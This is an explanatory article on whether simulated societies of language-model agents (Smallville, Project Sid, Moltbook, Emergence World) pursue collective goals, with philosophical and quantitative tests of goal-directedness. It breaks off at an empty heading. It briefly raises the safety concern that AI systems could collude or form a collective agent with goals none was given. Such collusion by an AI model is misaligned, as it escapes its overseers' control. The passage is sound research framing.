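# Do simulated societies of language-model agents pursue collective goals?

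## What language-model societies are and what was claimed about them

A language-model society is a group of software agents that share an environment and affect one another. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces what each agent says and does. Researchers and companies have built such groups since 2023, in simulated towns, in game worlds and on social networks where only agents may post. Some builders want believable stand-ins for people to test social theories on. Others want to know how agents behave over days or weeks without close supervision.

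In one of the first reports, *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small town called Smallville with 25 agents and gave one of them, a café worker named Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the invitation reached twelve other agents, and five of them came to the café at the right time. The researchers had also given one agent a crush on another, but they had not scripted the invitations, the decorating or the arrivals. *Generative Agents* notes in a footnote that its verbs for what the agents do are shorthand. The agents are meant to look believable, like animated Disney characters, and the wording does not imply genuine agency.

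Later reports went much further. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera, described groups of agents in the game Minecraft as reaching milestones on the way to "AI civilizations". In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a religion with five tenets and a holy book had appeared on Moltbook, a social network for agents only. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 27,269 agents on the same network, said they had built the social institutions of human societies in three to five days. In May, Fortune (2026) described five simulated worlds from the start-up Emergence AI. The world that ran on Claude ended as a largely stable democracy without crime, while the population of the one that ran on Grok died out within four days.

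Religion, civilisation and democracy are things that people do together, often on purpose, so using these words for groups of agents suggests that the groups had purposes too. In Smallville, the researchers typed in the goal of holding a party. The rest of the party was emergent, meaning that it arose from the agents' interaction and nobody had written it into any of them. For both the party and the larger claims, the remaining question is whether the group ever pursued anything beyond what people and software had put into its members.

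### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps no record from one call to the next. A character that lasts for days therefore needs software that stores its history and feeds the relevant part back in with each call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompt, processes the answer, calls tools, keeps track of the current state and runs all this in a loop. In a simulated society, the map, the clock and the rules of the world also shape behaviour. The wider term "scaffold" means everything around the model that affects what the agent does, including both the harness and the simulated world.

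Park and colleagues published their loop in enough detail to follow one agent through it. John Lin begins as a persona, a paragraph in which the researchers describe a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, has a wife, Mei, and a son, Eddy, who studies music theory, and thinks well of his neighbour Sam Moore. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory, so John starts the simulation with a job, a temperament and opinions about his neighbours, all written by the designers. If they had also given him an ambition, it would have been a seeded goal. A seeded goal is an aim that a designer, user or platform writes into one or more agents, such as Isabella's aim of holding a party.

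At each time step, the software adds to John's memory a sentence about each person and object within a preset distance. One of these sentences is about John seeing Eddy take a short walk. The designers choose the distance, draw the map and decide which objects have a condition that an agent can notice.

The memories soon outgrow what fits into a prompt, so the software ranks them:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

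Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so a memory last retrieved a day ago keeps about 89 per cent of its original recency value. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory comes in; the prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each of the three quantities to run from 0 to 1, and Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The software puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

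The memory retrieval formula strongly affects what a town ends up doing. An invitation that an agent hears on 13 February can affect its behaviour on the 14th only if the formula retrieves the invitation or a plan that mentions it. Doubling the weight on importance would make memories about elections displace memories about groceries.

The same memory also stores insights and plans. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the software asks the model what high-level questions the latest hundred records could answer, and saves the resulting insights. It also asks for a plan of each day in five to eight parts, then breaks the parts into hours and the hours into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. Park and colleagues explain that plans are needed because, if the software only asks the model what a student named Klaus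 should do right now, Klaus eats lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Much of what looks like steady purpose in these agents thus comes from software that requests a plan and keeps presenting it to the model.

The system then prompts the model to decide what John does. The prompt contains a summary of who he is, the date and time, what he is doing, what he has just seen, and a summary of related memories: Eddy is his son, has a composition to finish, and likes to walk when he is thinking about music. It ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. The model's output is a suggestion that he ask Eddy about the composition. Here too the designers influence the result, because they chose the question. A question about what John most needs at this moment could well lead to a different action.

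The software then carries out the answer. For a conversation, it calls the model once per line, alternating between John's memories and Eddy's. For a movement, the model picks from a list of places the agent knows, with an instruction to stay in the current area if the activity is possible there. An ordinary game algorithm then walks the figure across the map. If the action affects an object, the software prompts the model for the object's new state. For example, a coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

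John and any agent near enough to notice store what happened in memory, and the loop starts again. Agents influence each other through this memory step, because one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Any pattern properly called emergent has to arise through it.

Other systems implement the same steps differently. Project Sid has a bottleneck in front of the module that makes decisions, which its designers say lets them control what information gets through. To make an agent sociable, they let social information pass every time. In Emergence World, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* explains, actions from walking to arson are tools that the model can call, and an agent needs some of them to gain the energy that keeps it alive. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how agents on Moltbook have their persona in a file named SOUL.md and the platform's suggestions in another,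 SKILL.md, while a timer called the "heartbeat" wakes them at intervals of four hours or more to read and perhaps post.

### Three settings

Simulated towns are the smallest of these societies and the easiest to inspect, because one team writes every persona and can read every memory. They are also expensive for their size. Two game days in Smallville took several real days and thousands of dollars in model fees. In game worlds, agents can make and lose things, so researchers can measure progress in tools or division of labour. Simulated markets, where agents trade and researchers watch the prices, belong to the same category. Agent-only networks are several orders of magnitude larger, as a comparison in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) shows, and their builders control far less of what happens in them.

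| Setting | Number of agents | Duration | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated towns (Smallville, Emergence World) | 10 to 25 per town | Two game days to 15 days | Designers write personas, map, tools and rules, then mostly watch |
| Game worlds and markets (Minecraft in Project Sid) | 10 to over 1,000 | Twenty minutes to about four hours | Designers write personalities and tasks and set what information reaches each decision |
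| Agent-only networks (Chirper.ai, Moltbook) | About 65,000 to 2.6 million | Months | On Moltbook, owners write personas and can prompt their agents at any moment |

The right-hand column matters most for questions about goals. In a town, the human contribution comes mainly at the start, in files that anyone with access can read. On a network, it can come at any time, from thousands of people who have no duty to record it. Some projects mix the two. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought a personal agent for four weeks in June 2026. The agents drafted a charter for themselves on a forum the residents had built for them, while each ran errands for its owner.

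### Four claims that reports run together

The mildest claim is that a society shows statistical regularities in its totals. In most towns, for example, a few restaurants get most of the diners, though nobody intends that. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and two co-authors, 2026) reports such regularities in over 4 million Moltbook posts by about 185,000 active agents. Activity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small minority of agents does a very large share of the posting, and attention to a post fades with time much as it does on human sites. Limited attention alone can produce these patterns, so they could appear even if every agent had a different aim, or none.

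Coordination is a stronger claim, that the agents' actions fit together because the agents respond to each other, as when two people meet in a doorway and one steps back to let the other through. The five agents in a café at five o'clock coordinated in this sense, since they came because of an invitation that had passed between them. Commuters who are at a bus stop at eight o'clock because of the timetable have not coordinated. The difference is easy to miss with language models, because a common prompt can align the agents' actions as a timetable does.

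A shared goal is one that each of several agents holds separately. Passengers running for the same train have one, and any of them would keep running if the others gave up. Shared goals are easy to produce in a simulation. Huxiu notes that in one set of Project Sid's experiments, all 30 villagers received the same task, to survive and build up the village together, so the goal they shared was seeded.

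A group has a collective goal when that goal explains the group's behaviour better than the members' separate aims do. A village choir may be an example. Some members come for the music and others for the company, and over thirty years the whole membership changes. Yet whenever the conductor leaves, someone finds another, and when the hall closes, rehearsals move to the school. An observer who knows only that the choir keeps itself going will predict this better than one who knows what each singer enjoys. But two or three devoted members might account for all of it, and the same doubt applies to groups of agents.

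Crustafarianism, the Moltbook religion, shows how quickly a report can move from one claim to a stronger one. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of the platform's early days, found clusters of posts with words such as "covenant", "eternal prompt" and "amen". It left open whether this pattern in vocabulary came from templates in the prompts, emergent coordination or both. *Agents in the Wild* lists a theology, sacred texts and a doctrine of survival through backup files, which make the religion sound like a community with a cause. However, it counts only 153 posts and 51 subscribers, and acknowledges that the agents may only be reproducing patterns from their training data. To call this a collective goal, one would want some sign that the group acted to keep its religion going, beyond posting sermons.

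### Rival explanations

Five more ordinary explanations compete with any claim that a group has a goal.

A simulated society's goal may be seeded, meaning that somebody wrote it into the simulation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of simulation studies, calls this goal injection and cites a fake-news study whose prompts told the agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias".

Even when the prompt gives agents no aim, the scaffold can make a behaviour nearly unavoidable, for example when agents in the simulated world survive only if they perform certain actions.

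Human operators may have ordered the behaviour or typed the text themselves. Li reports that the security firm Wiz traced Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts, and that the news site 404 Media found a way for people to post directly as any agent. In *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, Cohney (2026) called the whole spectacle, including the religions, "digital theatre".

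Copies of one model tend to give similar answers, so agreement among a hundred of them may be a single answer counted a hundred times. The copies also share what the model learned in training, including descriptions of the classic social experiments that a simulation may be imitating.

Finally, selective reporting can make a rare or staged event look typical. Emergence AI ran each of its worlds several times and published figures from "one representative run". It says the overall behaviour was consistent between runs, though the numbers varied. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Li cites, found that several of the most widely shared Moltbook screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the platform.

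## Tests for whether a group of agents has a goal of its own

Whether a simulated society ever pursued a goal of its own depends on what counts as one, and the field has no agreed test. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals even to a single artificial agent. Philosophers have proposed criteria for people, animals and institutions, and computer scientists have turned some of these into formulas. Each criterion also admits cases that most people would reject, such as thermostats.

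### Predicting a system from its goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physical makeup and assumes that the thing works as its maker intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method can fail if someone has tampered with the clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

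Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires, in the fullest sense, if treating it as a rational agent that has them reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. The only way to confirm that it has them, he says, is to test how well this method predicts what it does. He contrasts this with the storytelling of astrology. People can make a horoscope fit almost any life, but its predictions come true only by luck or because they are so vague that nearly anything would confirm them.

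Dennett's thesis can apply to groups as well as single bodies. An observer can take the intentional stance towards a village, ignoring the individual villagers, and ask what the village knows and wants. Suppose the storehouse burns down and the observer correctly predicts that the village will rebuild it. If the next twenty predictions of this kind also come true, the village has a goal by Dennett's test.

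The test is easy to pass. Dennett applies the intentional strategy to clams, thermostats, and apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also applies it to lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground. If lightning can want something in this sense, we learn little from finding that a village of agents does too. But attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing, because the design stance, which predicts behavior from how a thing is designed to work, predicts everything it does with less effort. Nobody has such a shortcut for a person, since nobody can compute a person's day from the state of their neurons.

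Groups of language-model agents fall somewhere in between. Researchers can read the agents' personas, prompts and memories, and the rules of their world are code. They can therefore check the claim that the village wanted its storehouse back against a detailed account of the villagers, which hardly ever exists for human groups. If every villager's prompt includes an instruction to keep the village going, the rebuilding follows from the prompts, and attributing a desire to the village adds nothing to the prediction.

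Dennett also warns that people asked to put their desires into words end up declaring wants far more precise than the ones they had, and then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they declared. A diner who orders baked beans would object if the waiter asked how many, but Dennett thinks ordinary life constantly demands answers of this sort. Language-model agents face this pressure at every step, because their software prompts them for plans, reasons and posts. A manifesto on a forum is thus weak evidence of a goal. Whether it affects what the agents do next depends on whether the software retrieves it when they decide.

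A further weakness is that an observer can always find some goal that fits what a system has already done. In *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, a contributor suggests requiring that the goal also predict behaviour in situations unlike those from which the observer inferred it. Dennett's own defence supports a similar test. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes him describing regularities in what people do that assert themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", despite seemingly random physical disturbances. A being that tracked only physical paths would marvel that predictions from beliefs and desires still come true. The best evidence of a goal is therefore an outcome that a system keeps reaching by different routes.

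### How a group could have beliefs

Dennett's test doesn't specify what in a group could function as a belief or a desire. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit address this in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require any agent to have states that represent the world, states that motivate, and the capacity to process both and act on them. List and Pettit hold that these conditions are necessary and together sufficient for agency, and that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet them.

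In a simulated society, a shared ledger or noticeboard could serve as the representing states, and a charter as the motivating one. The third condition is harder to meet. A charter motivates a group only if a charter with different contents would have led the group to act differently. A group that drafts a charter and then carries on as before does not meet the condition.

A group's beliefs are not simply whatever most of its members believe, as a voting example shows. Three agents run a village and agree that it should repair its bridge if, and only if, the bridge is unsafe and the village can pay.

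| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Can the village pay? | Should it repair the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but majorities hold that the bridge is unsafe, that the village can pay and that it should not repair the bridge, which contradicts the rule all three accept. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a paradox legal scholars had found in courts where several judges vote on both the issues and the verdict.

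Pettit argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that declares purposes, and that such a group must enforce consistency as a group, because its members can each be consistent while the group is not. The village could vote only on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third. It would then repair the bridge even though two of its three members think it should not. Pettit considers a group that enforces consistency in this way an intentional subject in its own right.

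The example refutes the idea that a group's view is the majority's view, but it is consistent with a more careful account, in which the members' attitudes and the rules for combining them are enough to predict what the group does. Someone who knows all nine answers and the procedure can predict the repair with certainty, without referring to what the village believes.

Critics of group agency add that members can vote strategically. If Boris, who opposes the repair, knows that the village will derive its decision from the first two votes, he can vote that the bridge is safe. The village then concludes by two votes to one that the bridge is safe and leaves it alone, although two of its three members believe that it is dangerous. This judgement is baffling if we treat the village as an agent with beliefs, but easy to explain by what Boris wants.

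The origin of the procedure also matters. In Pettit's account, the members notice the contradiction and set up a way of deciding that avoids it. Critics have asked how a collective can do this before it is an agent. In a simulation, the designers may have supplied the voting rule, in which case the group's consistency comes from their design. A group that noticed the contradiction in its own votes and changed its rules in response would be much better evidence of a collective goal.

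### Measuring goal-directedness

Both philosophical tests are qualitative. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Roughly, MEG is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal in the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The next step is to work out how a system with that goal would behave. A clumsy agent may have a goal too, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids building in any assumption besides the goal. From these model behaviours, they pick the one that best predicts what the system does,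 and compare it with a uniform guess:

$$\text{MEG}_{U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}} \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, the probability with which it takes each action in each situation. U is the candidate utility function, and Π is the set of model behaviours for that function. The sum runs over all decisions D. Pa_D is what the system can respond to when it makes decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. One toss of a fair coin has an uncertainty of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

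MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. For a uniform guess, the average is −0.69. The mouse's MEG for wanting cheese is the difference, 0.19 nats, while a mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69.

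The same calculation works for a group. Suppose that each of ten agents attends an event with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the candidate group goal is high attendance, with utility equal to the number of agents who come. The most random behaviour with a given average attendance sends every agent with the same probability, so the best model again uses 0.9. For one agent, its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325, against −ln 2 for a uniform guess. Over ten decisions:

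$$\text{MEG} = 10 \times (\ln 2 - 0.325) \approx 3.68 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum score for ten decisions with two options each is 6.93 nats, which the group would reach if everybody always came. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 3.68 means that the observed attendance is typically about forty times as probable if the group has a goal as it is if the agents toss coins.

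Suppose instead that someone separately instructs each of the ten agents to attend, and that none of them knows about the others. Each agent scores 0.368 for the goal of attending, and the ten scores add up to 3.68. This sum must equal the group's score because total attendance is the sum of the individual attendances. MEG therefore establishes that the attendance is not accidental, but it cannot distinguish one group with a goal from ten individuals who each have one.

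Some variations on the case show what the score does and does not pick up.

| How the ten agents behave | MEG for attendance | MEG for another candidate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Each attends nine times in ten | 3.68 | |
| Each stays away nine times in ten | 3.68 | |
| Each obeys its owner nine times in ten, and owners say "go" half the time | 0 | 3.68 for obeying the owner |
| The first tosses a coin, and the others always copy it | 0 | 6.24 for all doing the same |

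The second row follows from the fact, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, that a system that reliably avoids an outcome scores as high as one that reliably seeks it. They mention that one could give avoidance a negative sign. The third row shows how a researcher might find out who wrote a goal by varying the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes with them. In the last row, the agents do influence each other, but the score still doesn't show who has the goal, because nine separate instructions to copy the first agent would produce exactly the same 6.24 nats.

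The result also depends heavily on the choice of candidate goal. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the candidate goal is to perform the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that computing MEG for a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The same applies to testing whether a network of agents that post about religion has the goal of posting about religion. The candidate goal needs to concern a later effect of the posts, such as the number of new members after a month.

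Achieving an easy goal is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four by ten squares with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the target area from one square to four along each of two sides. The agent behaved optimally every time, but its MEG for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, if almost any behaviour leads to survival in a simulated world, a village's survival there gives little reason to think that it aims to survive.

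Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, so a researcher cannot do it from observations alone. Running them is feasible in principle in a simulated town but hardly possible on a live social network. The experiments so far are small, and MacDermott and colleagues say the computation may become intractable in larger settings.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require specifying a candidate goal. They generate some policies by sampling random rewards and finding near-optimal policies for them, and others by choosing actions at random. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the first method to its probability under the second. In a stricter version, only a few situations carry a reward, so doing well requires planning ahead. In artificial worlds with ten states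 and four actions, high-scoring policies tended to keep their options open and rarely stayed in the same state. One could compute this ratio for a group's joint behaviour, but it would not show what the goal is or whether it belongs to the group or to its members.

### When several agents may count as one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) address the question that MEG leaves open. They are concerned with AI safety, particularly the possibility that several simple AI systems inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Following Dennett closely, they call a group a collective agent when one can predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They add the requirement that these predictions also hold when somebody intervenes.

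One test compares two models of the same system. The detailed model contains every member, what it cares about and how it would change its strategy if circumstances changed. The simple model contains a single agent with a single utility function. A translation maps changes in the detailed model to changes in the simple one. The researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as the members' preferences or the payoffs, and works out what the members would do. If the single agent's response would match theirs for every change the translation covers, the group may count as one agent.

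Their first example is the actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither component aims at a high reward, but together they behave as if they did. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-maximising agent is a valid simplification of the pair. If the rewards or the effects of the actions change, the pair's choice changes as that agent's would, once the critic has adjusted. In this sense, the pair has a goal that neither component has.

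The second example shows that the result can depend on the procedure. It simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen has a preference about how much the country should pollute, and each country votes. The study then shifted the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. A model was trained on 1,000 such shifts to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries, then tested on 500 others. The baseline forecast was that nothing would change.

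| How a country decides | Prediction error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total for all citizens, with payments that reward honest answers | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

With the same citizens, a country thus behaves much like a single agent under median voting but not when it draws a new dictator each time. The first procedure was certain to succeed, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same mathematical form as the utility the researchers assumed for the country. The result for median voting is more informative. It suggests that a designer who gives a simulated society a voting system may also be supplying much of the group's unity.

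Two agents with the same goal can behave differently from a single agent with that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents with identical payoffs, who each choose 0 or 1. Each gets two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. Two agents who each respond as well as possible to the other can also get stuck both choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model rules out an outcome that the pair may well reach, so it is not a valid simplification. It becomes valid if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt. In the terms defined earlier, these two agents have a shared goal, but whether they also have a collective goal depends on how they reason about each other.

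Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. Any system counts as an agent if its supposed goal is trivial, for instance if it is indifferent to everything, so they consider only agents whose behaviour changes with circumstances. If the members' strategies stay fixed whatever happens, then, under certain conditions on the translation, the group is not such an agent. The result would apply to ten agents who go to the café with probability 0.9 even after the party has moved elsewhere.

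The case is harder when ten agents do respond, each following its own instruction to attend. Maximising each agent's own attendance leads to the same choices as maximising the total, as long as no agent's coming affects whether another can come. The group can then be validly simplified to a single agent that wants a full café. The two descriptions predict different behaviour only when the agents' aims conflict or when one agent could help another. If two of the ten cannot find the café, a group that wants it full sends somebody to fetch them, while agents with separate instructions sit down without helping.

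The framework has not yet been applied to a real society of language-model agents. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest this as future work, for example to check whether AI systems that are supposed to debate each other have begun to collude. Their models describe only settled situations, in which every strategy fits the others. They do not cover agents that are still learning or that move in cycles, so they may not apply to a simulated town, which may never settle.

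### Is the goal only in the observer's mind?

All of these tests rely on an observer to pick the candidate goals and the variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it is applied to.

Some of their objections to MEG are technical. If there is no cheese in the grid, no strategy is better than any other, so wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as anything else. Random and optimal behaviour also look alike if a mouse is next to a black hole that swallows it whichever way it turns. They grant that problems of this kind are easy to fix, and MEG already deals with these two. When no action changes the utility, the best model is a uniform guess and the score is zero, which means there is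 no evidence of a goal.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger, and it would make the same run in each case. Similarly, someone could describe a village that builds a wall as seeking safety, copying its neighbours or using up its stone. Researchers cannot test every possible goal, but they can test one against another, and their conclusion is only as specific as the alternatives they have tested. A mouse that wants protein will choose differently from one that wants cheese if it can pick between cheese and a richer source of protein. If the village stops building when its neighbours do, it was probably copying them.

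The objection most relevant to societies is that MEG assumes a single agent in an otherwise random environment. Suppose two mice in a grid can see each other move. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first mouse expects of the second. A measure for groups may still be possible, because the causal games that Jørgensen and colleagues use represent agents who respond to each other. But methods that allow for several agents need more computation, which grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle, especially for a society of 25 agents who talk all day, which is far more complex than a thousand citizens who vote on one number.

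Looking for goals inside the agents might avoid the need for an observer's interpretation, but results from single networks are mixed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not store goals in any uniform way, though they allow that the program may have been at fault. Arghal and colleagues had more success with the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it found its way through a grid. They could decode roughly where the agent was, where the goal was and which moves it planned. A group has no single network to examine, so the nearest thing to its inner workings is the messages and files that its members share.

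One can also accept that goals depend on an interpretation and still deny that they are arbitrary. Xu and Rivera read Dennett as saying that whether something is a goal-directed agent has no observer-independent answer. Dennett wrote that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that only somebody using the intentional strategy can discern. The ten partygoers support a middle position. Two researchers who ask about attendance will both get 3.68 nats. They may disagree about whether attendance is the right question, but they can partly settle this by naming their candidate goals in advance and checking whose predictions are more accurate.

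Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They propose running simulations of many agents and watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first assuming any mental states. They concede that a simulation may not resemble the situations people care about, especially as people keep changing how they use these agents.

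Arghal and colleagues show that changing a single agent's world can reveal a lot about it. When they rotated and mirrored the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant change in how well the agent did. They then added a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked the key up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This was probably a habit of the model's, since keys in stories and games are usually there for a reason, but anyone who saw only those moves might have concluded that the agent wanted keys. A simulated town contains many such props, and a town hall could similarly prompt agents to hold meetings.

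### Five questions to put to a reported case

The five questions below are a working list of tests, not an agreed standard. Each suggests something a reader can check, but none is sufficient on its own.

1. Prediction: does a group goal predict the behaviour better than the members' own aims and the rules of their world? The comparison has to include the prompts and the procedures, because in the bridge example these were enough to explain a decision that most members opposed.
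2. Interaction: does the pattern need the agents to affect one another? A researcher can find out by running the same agents in isolation, or by shuffling their messages. Riedl's measures of synergy, meaning information about an outcome that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone, address the same question statistically.
3. Correction: does the group change its means when something disturbs it? Blocking the usual route to the supposed goal, or removing the member who has done most for it, shows whether others find a new way.
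4. Source: who wrote the goal? It may have come from a designer's prompt, a platform's suggestions, an owner's message or the model's training. Varying each of these, as in the example of the obedient partygoers, shows which of them the behaviour follows.
5. Repetition: does the pattern recur across runs, wordings and models? If it appears only in one run, it may be an accident. If it appears in every run of one model and in no other, it is probably a habit of that model.

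If a pattern of behavior fails the prediction test, there is no reason to speak of a collective goal. If it arises without any interaction among the agents, it is at most a shared goal. The source of a goal matters mainly for whether the goal was emergent. A charity still has a goal when its aims come from its founder's will, and a group of agents could likewise take a seeded goal and pursue it as a group, in ways that no member's instructions explain.

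A group might reach different aims in repeated runs of the same simulation, since even Jørgensen's two agents with identical payoffs can settle on either of two outcomes. In such cases, the group should still tend, in each run, to keep whatever aim it has reached and return to it after a disturbance.

The partygoers with separate instructions do badly on this list, despite their 3.68 nats. Their instructions predict everything they do, they would come just as often if they never met, and someone outside the group wrote the goal. They might pass the repetition test, since any competent model can follow an instruction to attend. The correction test would distinguish them most clearly from a group that wanted a party. If the café closed for the day, each of them might look for a way in, but none would have a reason to find another room and tell the others.

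## Simulated towns

The party in Smallville is still the best-documented case of agents arranging something together, because Park and colleagues could read every agent's memory and see who had heard about it from whom. Another team has since rerun the party under changed conditions. The five towns of Emergence World lasted much longer and produced more dramatic stories, but they are less well documented.

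### One party, step by step

Isabella's seeded goal already specified that the party would be at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. She invited friends and customers whenever she ran into them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. When Maria Lopez, a close friend and regular customer, came in, Isabella asked her to help, and Maria agreed. That night Maria, who had a seeded crush on Klaus, asked him to the party, and he accepted. They were two of the five guests who came at 5 p.m. the next day.

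After the two days, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents to find out how far the news had spread. When an agent claimed to know about the party, they searched its memory for the conversation in which it had heard. None of the twelve agents who reported hearing the news had made it up. The researchers had also planted a second piece of news, Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor, which spread from Sam to seven others. Over the same two days, the number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of a possible 300.

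Seven agents were invited to the party but did not attend. Three, including Rajiv, a painter busy with an upcoming show, said they had other commitments. The other four said in interviews that they would have liked to go, but their plans for the 14th did not include it. Memory retrieval can also fail. Tom said he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there if it happened. The software had retrieved his memory of agreeing to talk at the party but not his memory of hearing about it.

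In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Park said of the town, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." This is fair for the guest list and the way the news spread. But according to the paper's abstract, the party grew from one idea supplied by a user, while a later section lists two, the party and the crush, and the only romantic date it describes came from the crush.

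The agents contributed to the seeded goal mostly by carrying it out. They passed on the invitation, decorated the room and turned up. Maria's afternoon of decorating is the clearest case of another agent working on the party and not just attending it. Others suggested ideas to Isabella, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She rarely said no, though the ideas did not suit her character, and she later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, had made the agents too cooperative. If so, the other agents did change Isabella's aims a little, but through a politeness that all the agents got from the same model.

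Park and colleagues also interviewed agents with some types of memory withheld and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. On a rating scale similar to the one used in chess, the full design scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 without any memory. Answers that human crowdworkers wrote in character scored 23.0. These scores apply only to the interviews. Every agent had already spent both simulated days running on the full design, and the researchers did not rerun the town without reflection or planning, because each new run would have unfolded differently. So we can't tell from this test which parts of the design the party depended on.

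### The same town during an epidemic

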